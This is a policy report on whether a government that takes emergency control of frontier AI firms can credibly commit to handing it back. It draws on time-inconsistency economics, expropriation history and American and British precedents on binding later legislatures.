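# Whether a Government Can Credibly Commit in Advance to Giving Up Control of AI Firms

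## What state control of an AI firm is and what giving it up would involve

State control of an AI firm is a government's power to decide what the firm builds, releases or sells. A government can get that power by buying shares, issuing emergency orders, or taking custody of the firm's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It can also have much of that power without owning anything. This report concerns the "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, none of which the state owns.

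A government that took over an AI firm in an emergency might promise to return control to private owners on a set date or once a stated condition was met. Whether anyone should believe the promise depends partly on what the emergency was. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article from June 2026, gives four events that could push Washington toward a takeover: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold (by lowering the barriers to biological engineering, for instance), a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Some of these might pass, but military dependence probably wouldn't, at least not on a schedule anyone could set in advance.

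### The forms of control, from weak to strong

State control of an AI firm ranges from being its customer or testing its models to seizing it outright. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order denies officials any authority to turn it into a licensing requirement. Officials kept the detailed framework private. They reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready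 as possible, and seem to have left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Fortune, 2026). Such access need not give officials a copy of the weights, since testers can send questions to a model that runs on the company's own machines.

Emergency orders go further, because the firm can't decline them. The main American statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might use the act to reserve so much computing hardware for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalization with no change of owner, though using the act this way is disputed, especially if Congress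 and the courts have not agreed. The government can also use export controls, which in June 2026 took two Anthropic models out of public use for more than two weeks.

A golden share lets the state veto certain named decisions while private owners keep the profits and run the business day to day. The US government got one in US Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm in 2025. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) names US Steel and Intel as existing federal stakes. The US Steel share lets the president block, among other things, a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A golden share in an AI firm could let the state block the release of a new model or the sale of the company to a foreign buyer.

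A minority stake makes the state a part-owner, and its control depends more on the contract than on the size of the stake. Such holdings are no longer rare in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates the Trump administration has equity, warrants or golden shares in roughly 20 private companies.

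Majority ownership lets the state elect the board and, through it, choose the chief executive. The US government had that position in General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy, and it eventually sold its shares at a loss of about $10 billion. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 would bring the largest AI firms close to majority state ownership by moving half their stock into a public fund.

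The last form of control is full operation by the state, which would leave any remaining private owners with no decisions to make. Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes a version in which the US government merges the development of human-level AI into a single project under its direct control, with a board that has legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of each new model.

The order is rough and in places misleading. A government that owns a tenth of a firm's shares but must vote with management has less say over a product launch than an official who can threaten export controls. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the release restrictions of 2026 gave the president control over frontier models without any transfer of shares or explicit authority from Congress. The Cairo Review also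 puts authority ahead of ownership, and calls the gradual process "soft nationalization." A promise to sell shares may therefore leave most of the government's control in place.

### Where the United States stands

The best-documented federal stake in a technology company is in Intel, a chipmaker rather than a frontier AI developer. On August 22, 2025, the government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) explains that the money came from federal grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid. Intel described the holding as passive. The government got no board seat or special information rights, and it agreed to vote with the board "with limited exceptions," according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

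The deal also gave the government a warrant, which is the right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at an initial price of $20 each. Two weeks after the agreement, Intel (2025) filed a registration that would let the government resell its holding, including the warrant, but would not require it to.

The government's stake in Intel was 9.9% on the day of the deal. In August 2026 Intel offered about 210 million new shares at $95 each, and the underwriters took up another 32 million, according to Boardroom Alpha, a service that tracks company filings. The new shares will have reduced the government's percentage unless it bought more. At $95 its original shares were worth about $41 billion, more than four times the purchase price. That gives the government a reason to sell if it wants cash, or to hold on if it expects the price to keep rising.

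No such deal exists with an AI developer, but in early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its equity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a shared fund similar to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported a few days later that Anthropic and the White House had not talked about a stake.

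The talks were at a very early stage. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress, whereas the government bought into Intel under the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law for semiconductor manufacturing. The article also raises a conflict of interest, since a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial stake in its own decisions about whether to hold back an OpenAI model. By late September OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the same 5% worth about $70 billion.

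Trump said in June that the government might take direct stakes in AI firms, but his administration's largest step since then was toward self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as self-policing, with outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," which leaves room for a tougher regime. As of early December 2026, the US government had not formally taken over any frontier developer, so how it would give one back is still hypothetical. This is the best time to ask, because a government that has not yet taken control has less to lose by committing to give it up.

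### What a complete handover includes

In a real emergency, a government would probably take control by several of these routes at once. To give the firm back completely, it would then have to deal with four things.

1. Shares and votes. The state sells or returns its stock, along with any warrants, board seats and veto shares. If it sells every ordinary share and keeps a golden share, it still controls whatever the veto covers.
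2. Legal powers over the firm. Emergency orders, export restrictions, priority claims on computing hardware and conditions in government contracts all have to end. These powers come from statutes and agreements, so a sale of stock leaves them untouched.
3. The state's copies of model weights. The firm needs the current weights back, including those of any model it trained under state control, and the state has to stop holding its own copies.
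4. Staff and data that moved into secret work. Researchers may have taken security clearances and joined classified projects, and the firm's data may sit in government facilities beside material it is not allowed to see.

Outsiders can check the first item fairly easily, because companies and governments leave records when they trade large blocks of stock. The second is harder to check. Anyone can read a repealed statute, but the review framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so outsiders cannot confirm that officials have stopped using it.

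Classified work is also hard to hand back, because employees who return to the firm must still keep it secret. A researcher who spent two years improving a model inside a classified program may be unable to tell colleagues at the firm what worked. Declassification would fix this, but only the government can decide to declassify. According to the Cairo Review, classified development and secure facilities for selected models are likely to come before any hard nationalization, so this problem could arise even if the state never owned the firm.

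### Why weights are not like a factory

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard compares a frontier lab with a steel mill and grants that they are partly alike. Both need enormous capital, and both turn raw inputs into something the rest of the economy relies on. The comparison fails when the government gives up control. A government that returns a mill no longer has it, but a model's weights are a file, so the government can return them and still keep a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

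A government that took control of an AI firm would have a legitimate reason to copy the firm's model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that, without government help, private firms may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing weights. An obvious early step would be to move the weights into secure government facilities, which keep backups.

The government could then delete its copies of the model, but it would have difficulty proving that it had deleted them all. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is blank, but to confirm that no other disk holds the file, the inspector would have to search every machine the government uses, including classified ones. An intelligence agency seems unlikely to open those to a private company's auditors. Even an honest certificate of deletion might be wrong, because the official who signs it may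 not know about a copy that another agency made. It is also unclear what counts as a copy, because engineers can retrain a model for military use, or train a smaller model on its answers, and end up with different weights that do much the same job.

A leftover copy soon stops being much of a commercial threat. Frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, and jhallard describes labs trading places at the top of the rankings within weeks or even days. A government that kept a three-year-old model would not be much of a competitor, but it might still be able to use the model for surveillance or for attacking computer networks, because an old model keeps those capabilities after better ones come out. The fast pace also means that a firm that gets back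 only the weights it surrendered two years earlier receives something close to worthless, so the third item on the list has to cover the newest models as well as the original ones.

### The promise itself

Some people who want state control would not promise to end it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the United States should turn them into public agencies, with research run like the national laboratories and computing run like a water or power utility. Their proposal includes no return to private ownership. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, which calls for outright expropriation and offers the owners "$20 and bus fare." People who hold these views worry that a later government will sell the firm. They still matter to the question of exit, because voters could put them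 in charge of a firm that an earlier government had promised to return.

A government's promise to give up control of an AI firm is a credible commitment if others have reason to believe it because breaking it would leave the government worse off than keeping it. Good intentions are not enough, because a government can change its mind. Investors deciding whether to hold their shares through a takeover, or researchers deciding whether to stay, need to know what the government would lose by doing so.

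A government can try to raise that loss or to remove its own control over the decision. A sunset clause automatically ends a power on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. In an independent trust, trustees outside the government's chain of command hold the state's shares and vote them for the state's benefit. In escrow, a third party holds an asset, such as the firm's shares or a copy of its weights, and must release it when stated conditions are met.

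## Why a sincere promise to hand back control may later be broken

A government can sincerely promise to give up control and later have good reason to break that promise, even if the same people are still in power. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to promise today is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the idea its standard form. It showed that a government can do better by following a rule than by choosing the best action at each moment, even if it wants only what the public wants and knows when and how strongly its actions will take effect. The older argument for fixed rules was that officials lack this knowledge.

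One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government may announce that it will never build the levees, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect them once they live on the plain, so they build there anyway, and the army engineers then build the levees.

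Patents are closer to the case of an AI firm. A patent promises an inventor some years of monopoly as a reward. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it immediately. A government that waited until then to decide each case would therefore refuse every patent, and people would soon stop expecting patents and lose that reason to invent.

### From patents to AI firms

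A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's proof has two periods. In the first, people take some action x. In the second, the government chooses a policy p. Public welfare S depends on both, and x depends on the policy that people expect. If the government waits until the second period to choose, x already lies in the past, and the best p is the one at which

∂S/∂p = 0.

If the government could fix p at the start, it would also count the effect of p on what people do beforehand. The best p would then be the one at which

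∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0.

The extra term is the value of the behavior that the expected policy causes. It is zero only if people ignore the policy they expect or if their behavior does not affect welfare.

Suppose the government takes control of an AI firm in an emergency and promises to return it in two years. It makes the promise because it needs cooperation from owners and staff that it can't easily compel. Owners can put more money into chips and data centers or hold it back, and researchers can stay or resign. They believe the promise and cooperate. Two years later, the data centers are running, the firm has trained a new model, and the government has these benefits whether or not it gives up control.

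Suppose cooperation is worth $40 billion to the government, and control after the handover date is worth another $30 billion. The government is $10 billion better off if it wins cooperation and then leaves than if it gets no cooperation and stays, so making the promise and keeping it is a good plan. But by the handover date it already has the $40 billion and would get nothing in return for giving up the $30 billion, so it stays. Owners and researchers can work this out in advance, so they don't cooperate, and the government loses the $10 billion that an enforceable promise would have brought it.

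Kydland and Prescott suspected that something like this was already happening in the oil industry of the 1970s. Some politicians wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits. They correctly argued that the tax could not affect decisions the companies had already made. But investors who expected more such taxes would put less money into new sources of oil. Having honest officials does not prevent this problem, because the case for rules does not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil."

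The proof also assumes that the government's aims stay the same throughout, but they may change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of rival states. They point out that a country's decision-makers change over time, and that the same people can come to want different things, especially as great power comes within reach. Owners of an AI firm face both risks, because the officials who made the promise may be gone by the handover date, and those who remain may have grown used to running the firm.

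### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, described the investor's side of the problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the "obsolescing bargain." A mining company deciding where to dig can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets at this stage as hostages. The government can then demand higher taxes or even seize the mine.

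Investors can partly protect themselves against this by building alliances, as Chile's treatment of two American copper companies shows. Chile nationalized Kennecott in 1971, but the company had built alliances inside the country and abroad, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Kennecott's alliances made it more expensive for Chile to take the mines, though evidently not enough to stop it from doing so.

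The theory predicts less well outside mining. Eden and colleagues report that manufacturers, particularly in high technology, mostly kept their leverage because the host country still needed their next product or process. In Mexico, foreign carmakers even gained bargaining power over time as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Vernon's later work summed up the government's attitude after a company has arrived as "What have you done for me lately?", and Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, notes that by 1998 Vernon saw rich countries making similar demands of companies at home.

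An AI firm resembles both a mine and a high-technology manufacturer. The investment in its data centers and existing model weights is already sunk, so a government that holds them has little reason to keep paying for them. But the government still needs the firm's researchers, because it will soon want the next model. If staff could credibly threaten to leave when the state missed the handover date, they would have more leverage than Anaconda ever had. That leverage might not last, however. Patell and Guest note that AI systems already help to develop their successors, and some researchers expect them to do more of this work over time. If the next model depends less on the people who built the last one, the firm's bargaining position will be closer to that of a copper mine.

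Investors sometimes protect themselves by holding back part of their investment. In 1981 Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When the company resumed the project, it split the investment into six stages so that the government would always have a reason to keep the terms attractive. Owners of an AI firm could likewise fund new data centers in stages. The drawback is that the government most wants the full investment at once during an emergency.

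### The handover condition

A government will keep its promise if K, the cost to it of breaking the promise, is at least as large as B, what it gains by keeping control:

K ≥ B.

B includes only the value of deciding what the firm builds, who else may use its models and what it charges. The usefulness of the models is not itself a reason to keep control, because a government that returned the firm could still buy access to them like any other customer.

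Suppose that in calm times keeping control of the firm is worth $30 billion to the government (B) and breaking its promise costs it $50 billion (K). Breaking the promise would leave the government $20 billion worse off, so it hands over the firm. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a crisis is under way on the handover date, and that B in a crisis is equally likely to be any value between $60 billion and $260 billion. Even the lowest of these values exceeds the $50 billion cost of breaking the promise, so the government hands over the firm only in calm times, and the chance of handover is 75%.

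An obvious remedy is to raise K. At $120 billion, K is large enough to outweigh B in the milder crises, those between $60 billion and $120 billion. They cover 60 of the 200 billion dollars in the range, or 30% of all crises. The chance of handover becomes

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.825, or 82.5%.

The government would now lose more than twice as much by breaking the promise, and it is 7.5 percentage points more likely to keep it.

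| K, in billions of dollars | Crises in which the government still leaves | Chance of handover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 75% |
| 60 | 0% | 75% |
| 120 | 30% | 82.5% |
| 220 | 80% | 95% |
| 260 | 100% | 100% |

Raising K from $50 billion to $60 billion doesn't change the chance of handover, because no crisis is mild enough for the increase to matter. Each further $10 billion raises the chance by only 1.25 percentage points. Halving the chance of a crisis while leaving K at $50 billion would raise the chance of handover to 87.5%, which is higher than raising K to $120 billion would achieve. But a government has more influence over K than over crises.

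Growing AI capability can lead a government to break its promise even without a crisis. Suppose calm-time B is $30 billion after two years and doubles every year, reaching $60 billion after three. If K is $50 billion, the government would keep a promise to leave after two years but break a promise to leave after three, because B exceeds K about nine months after the second anniversary. Doubling K delays that point by only one year, so a promise with a distant date needs a very large penalty behind it.

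Nobody has measured B for an AI firm, and it may not double every year. It could fall if rival firms caught up, because controlling one of many equal developers is worth less than controlling the leader. But the gain from keeping an asset can also rise quickly for reasons unrelated to an emergency. The government's Intel shares gained about $32 billion in roughly a year. If the government had promised to sell them back at the original price, it would have gained that much by breaking the promise.

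### What K consists of

Several things can add to K. A court might award damages, private investors might invest elsewhere, and other firms might stop trusting the government. Staying in control could also require new legislation, which takes time and favors to pass, and voters might punish the people responsible.

Only losses caused by breaking the promise belong on this list. Patell and Guest explain that money spent up front is a poor signal in their case, because a government that secretly meant to break its word would gain so much from being believed that it would spend the money too. The same applies to an AI firm. If officials set up an expensive transition office on the day they take control, they spend the same amount whether or not they leave, so the office adds nothing to K. A deposit that they forfeit by staying would add to K.

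The size of K also depends on how the penalty compares with what AI brings in. Patell and Guest warn that sums which look very large today might seem trivial after a period of massive economic growth. A fixed penalty of $50 billion has this weakness, but one set at, say, a quarter of the firm's market value on the handover date would grow with at least part of the temptation to keep control.

The prospect of losing votes is a doubtful source of K. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the breach seemed to benefit the country. Many voters might feel no more sympathy for the owners of an AI firm, and in a crisis they might prefer that the government keep control. K would then fall just as B rose. If K is $120 billion in calm times but only $80 billion in a crisis, the chance of handover in the worked example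 drops from 82.5% to 77.5%.

Making rules hard to change leaves a similar gap. Kydland and Prescott suggested making policy rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations," for example by requiring a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. The exception is reasonable for tax rates, but when a government has taken over an AI firm because of an emergency, it covers the case that owners fear most.

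The timing of the penalty also matters. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalized the local petrol distribution business of three American oil companies. The United States cut off aid the next year under the Hickenlooper Amendment, a law that punished governments for taking American property without compensation. Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the remaining petrol distributors because, with the aid already gone, it had nothing further to lose. The same could happen with an AI firm. If the government incurs all of K as soon as it misses the date for selling its shares, it has no reason left to return the weights. A separate penalty for each part of the promise it breaks, or for each month of delay, would avoid this.

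### Reputation and the last decision

Reputation could be the largest part of K, and it needs no court. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1994, modeled how it works between a company and a foreign government that no court can force to pay. In every period the company decides how much to invest. The investment produces some output r, and the government either takes its agreed share t or seizes everything. If it seizes everything, the company never invests there again. When the government cares only about the expected amount of money, it keeps the agreement if

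t + αV ≥ r,

where V is what the government can expect from the company in future and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next period compared with this one. Moving t to the other side gives αV ≥ r − t. This is the handover condition again, with lost future dealings as K and the extra output from seizure as B.

The result depends heavily on how patient the government is. Suppose the willing cooperation of private firms is worth $5 billion a year to the government, starting next year. If the government gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before, losing that cooperation forever costs it $45 billion, nearly all of K in the worked example. If the weight is 50%, the loss is only $5 billion. An official who expects to leave office soon may well use the lower weight.

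Concern for their reputation has restrained governments fairly well in ordinary times. According to figures that Thomas and Worrall collected, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, but these firms accounted for only 4.4% of the value of foreign-owned business there. But many expropriations followed a revolution, a change of regime or independence, as in Cuba, Chile and Angola. The new rulers had not made the original promises, and some probably did not care much about future investors.

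Thomas and Worrall also found that in the best agreement for the company, the government gets little or nothing at first and much more later. A government that is about to be paid has more to lose by seizing the firm, so the company can safely invest more as time goes on. An emergency takeover reverses this order, since the state gets the firm's cooperation first and can then expect only to lose by handing back control. Owners could correct some of that by offering the state a reward for leaving, such as several years of cheap access to new models that starts only after the handover.

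All of this assumes that the parties will deal with each other again. Thomas and Worrall observe that in a one-period game, or in the last period of a longer one, the government would certainly expropriate, and the company would foresee this and never invest. AI might bring such a last period. Patell and Guest note that states hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, and that a state with a decisive lead in AI might "outgrow the international system entirely." They are concerned with foreign rivals, but the argument also applies to owners and staff. A government whose AI systems could design their own successors and earn their own revenue would need neither private money nor private researchers, so owners and staff could not deter it by threatening to refuse to work with it again.

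Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might happen after AI reaches general human-level abilities, describes an extreme case of this problem. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build such AI might become more powerful than everyone else combined. It could still give power back, but only by choice. The note describes this scenario as speculative and dependent on how fast and how concentrated progress is.

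The possibility that private cooperation will permanently stop mattering to a government weakens reputation even if this never happens. If the patient government that stands to lose $45 billion faces a 20% chance of this each year, the weight it gives each later year falls from 90% to 72% of the year before (0.9 times the 0.8 chance that cooperation still matters). The cost of a lost reputation then falls to about $13 billion, which is no longer enough to make the government keep its promise in calm times, when B is $30 billion.

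The real figure may be higher, because the US government deals with thousands of other companies. Drug makers, chipmakers and lenders would all see how it treated an AI firm, and it would still need them unless AI replaced most of the economy. Patell and Guest also doubt that a government could ever ruin its reputation without consequences, though they think the remaining consequences would probably not be enough by themselves to secure a handover. Reputation can support a handover while AI remains one important industry among several. It is weakest if control of AI comes to decide everything else, which is also when owners would most want to rely on it.

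### The case for leaving a way out

A promise that binds even in a true emergency may be unwise, although a larger K has looked like an improvement so far. Suppose that a week before the handover date, the firm's newest model turns out to make biological weapons much easier to build, and the private owners are not ready to secure it. With K at $260 billion, the government would still hand back control. If B measures a real benefit to public safety and not just an advantage to the people in office, most citizens would want the government to break its promise.

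In a well-known model of central banking, a government that wants low inflation appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but suffers a loss if it does so. In ordinary times the loss would outweigh the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can resist the government. After an extreme shock the benefit would be greater than the loss, so the banker does what the government wants. An intermediate loss can work better than no loss, which would give the government full discretion, or an unlimited loss, which would bind it to a rigid rule, because it keeps the government to the policy except when the stakes are very high.

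For an AI firm, K can serve as the price of such an escape clause. If K is $120 billion, the government leaves in calm times and mild crises but stays in severe ones. Suppose breaking the promise does $120 billion of harm to owners, staff and the government's credibility. In the worked example, B exceeds $120 billion 17.5% of the time, and then averages $190 billion. A rigid rule would force the government out in those cases, at a net loss of $70 billion each time, or an expected loss of about $12 billion. The rigid rule is still better if owners and staff would provide more than $12 billion worth of extra cooperation when the handover is certain rather than 82.5% likely.

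Paying the owners the price would narrow that gap. They would then get either their firm back or a large sum, so they would have less reason to hold back at the start. Researchers would need a share of the money too, since the government can't seize their work.

A price on keeping control also avoids an argument over what counts as an emergency. If a promise has an exception for emergencies, someone has to judge whether one exists, and the government will usually want to be the judge. With a price, the government can keep control for any reason, but a weak reason will not be worth $120 billion. This works only if the cost matters to the people who decide. Taxpayers would pay most of the $120 billion, while a president who kept control would enjoy much of the benefit, so the K the president weighs could be far smaller than the sum in the contract.

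## Whether law can bind a later government

A government that wants to make its promise hard to break will probably start by writing it into law. Congress could pass an act that orders the state to sell its shares in an AI firm by a fixed date. But a later Congress could repeal that act by the same simple majority that passed it.

William Blackstone, the English jurist, gave the classic statement of this rule in 1765: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." Justice David Souter quoted the passage in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Blackstone reasoned that Parliament has no superior on earth, and that a Parliament able to bind a later one would be its superior. A. V. Dicey, who wrote the leading Victorian textbook on the British constitution, agreed, arguing that because Parliament can make or unmake any law, it can't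 make one that a later Parliament is unable to unmake.

Lawyers call it entrenchment when today's lawmakers try to get round this rule by stopping later ones from changing a law through the ordinary procedure.

### Britain's fixed-term parliaments

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 was meant to secure a promise between coalition partners. The Liberal Democrats, the smaller party, feared that the Conservative prime minister would call an early election as soon as it suited his party. The act therefore set elections five years apart. An early election required either the votes of two-thirds of the House of Commons (434 of 650 members) or the government's defeat in a vote of confidence.

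On October 28, 2019, Boris Johnson's government asked the Commons for an early election and got 299 votes, short of the 434 that the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election for December 12 despite the act. As an ordinary bill, it needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it by 438 votes to 20. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

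The second vote would also have met the two-thirds requirement, because the main opposition party had changed its mind overnight. The government no longer needed two-thirds, though, because the act required a special majority to call an early election but not to change the act itself. An American statute that required two-thirds of Congress to extend state control of an AI firm would have the same gap.

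### Completed grants and reserved powers

American legislatures are bound by a written constitution, so courts can sometimes hold them to what their predecessors did. The first important case, *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), arose from a land fraud. In 1795 Georgia's legislature, many of whose members had taken bribes, sold about 35 million acres to speculators. Voters removed many of them, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Supreme Court sided with a man who had bought some of the land later. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal another's general laws, but held that it can't undo a completed act such as a grant of land. The decision rested partly on the Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts.

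*Fletcher* suggests that owners of an AI firm should want property now rather than a promise of property later. If the state leaves the shares in the owners' names and only leases the firm for two years, the owners already have title when the lease ends, and a government that wants to stay must take something new from them. Christopher Serkin's *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* (2011) describes how American local governments bind their successors through contracts and transfers of property, even though they cannot pass an unrepealable law. In 2008, for example, Chicago leased out its parking meters for 75 years, and later city councils have had to compensate the operator when they take meters out of use. Serkin worried that such deals move power from future voters to present ones.

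A government cannot sign away some of its powers. Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries and soon afterward outlawed them. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public safety and morals. Courts have not settled whether this "reserved powers" doctrine limits the federal government in the same way. If it does, a promise to return shares might hold up because it concerns property, but a promise never again to restrict the release of a dangerous model probably would not, because it would give up the power to protect public safety.

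Another limit of the Contract Clause is that it applies only to the states. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to strike down New Jersey's repeal of a promise to a port authority's bondholders, so it can still stop a breach outright. At the federal level, the Court has said that Congress can bind its successors to some extent by creating vested rights, but has admitted that the extent "remains somewhat obscure." A promise from California to return an AI firm would thus have firmer legal support than the same promise from the federal government.

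### The savings banks' bargain

*Winstar*, a case about accounting, is the closest American precedent for a broken handover promise. High interest rates in the early 1980s ruined hundreds of savings and loan associations, or "thrifts," which had lent for decades at low fixed rates. About 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close every insolvent thrift, so regulators persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over.

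Since the regulators were short of cash, they offered the buyers favorable accounting treatment. A buyer could treat the gap between a failed thrift's debts and its assets as an asset, called "supervisory goodwill." It could count this goodwill toward its required capital reserves and write it off over as long as 40 years. Glendale Federal, which had a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by more than $734 million. Without the favorable treatment, the takeover would have immediately made Glendale insolvent by about $460 million.

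In 1989 Congress passed a reform law that stopped thrifts from counting goodwill in this way, with a short transition period. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts in the test case for having too little capital. Glendale avoided seizure by raising a large sum from private investors. This is a clear example of time inconsistency, because by 1989 the buyers had already taken on the bad debts and keeping the promise had become inconvenient for the government.

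The government defended itself with the "unmistakability" doctrine, under which a contract does not surrender a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Souter answered that the thrifts did not deny Congress's right to change the law and claimed only that the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a person who promises that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can control the rain, so the promise means that the person will pay if it does not rain. Making the government pay under such a contract leaves Congress free to legislate, so the doctrine does not apply. The doctrine would apply if a company with a contractual tax exemption sued to get its taxes back, because a refund would have the same effect as blocking the tax.

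Seven of the nine justices found the government liable, but they disagreed on why. Antonin Scalia, writing for three of them, thought that the doctrine applied and that the thrifts had satisfied it. He argued that a promise to regulate in a certain way for as long as the government chooses would be no promise at all, so the contracts must have meant more than that. A pledge to return an AI firm "when the emergency is over" comes close to such an empty promise if the government decides when the emergency is over. Owners would do better with a contract that sets a return date and requires the Treasury to pay if the firm has not been returned by then, even if a new law forbids its return.

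The official who signs that contract must also have the authority to do so. This was easy to show in *Winstar*, because Congress had expressly allowed the deposit insurer to guarantee buyers against losses. It would be harder to show for the recent federal stakes in private companies. Those have gone ahead without clear government-wide authority from Congress, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), a Cato Institute article. Federal law also generally bars officials from promising money that Congress has not appropriated. If a president took over an AI firm in a hurry and signed a generous exit contract without Congress, the owners might be unable to enforce it in court.

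### What the thrifts recovered

The Supreme Court decided only that the government was liable, and sent the cases back to a lower court to work out the damages. The 122 cases involved about 400 institutions and claims of $30 billion. By July 2001 only about 15 had ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress in early 2010 that 12 were still open. The last closed in December 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the law.

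*United States v. Winstar Corp*, an encyclopedia article on the litigation, reports that 13 settlements and judgments had brought the plaintiffs $1.158 billion by the middle of 2000. It also lists the results of 11 cases that went to judgment, and the plaintiffs got nothing in six of them. Anchor Savings Bank got the most, a total that reached $419.6 million in 2015, according to *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015), a notice from the bank's own lawyers, Jones Day. California Federal received $23 million.

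Glendale asked for more than $1 billion in lost profits, according to the Federalist Society's *New Chapter Opens in Goodwill Litigation*, which lawyers for the thrifts wrote. A trial judge awarded it about $909 million in 1999 on another theory. An appeals court threw out that figure, and Glendale received $381 million in 2004, roughly what it had spent because of the breach. Judges were reluctant to guess what a thrift would have earned if Congress had kept the bargain. They would find it even harder to guess for an AI firm, whose profits might depend on models not yet built.

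### General laws and emergencies

The government has a further defense when it breaks a contract by passing a law that applies to everyone. Under the "sovereign acts" doctrine, the government as a contractor is not liable for its "public and general" acts as a lawmaker. In one case, a buyer named Horowitz bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. Another federal agency then stopped all rail shipments of silk, and the price fell before the goods arrived. The Supreme Court refused Horowitz damages in 1925 because a private seller delayed by the same embargo would not have owed them either.

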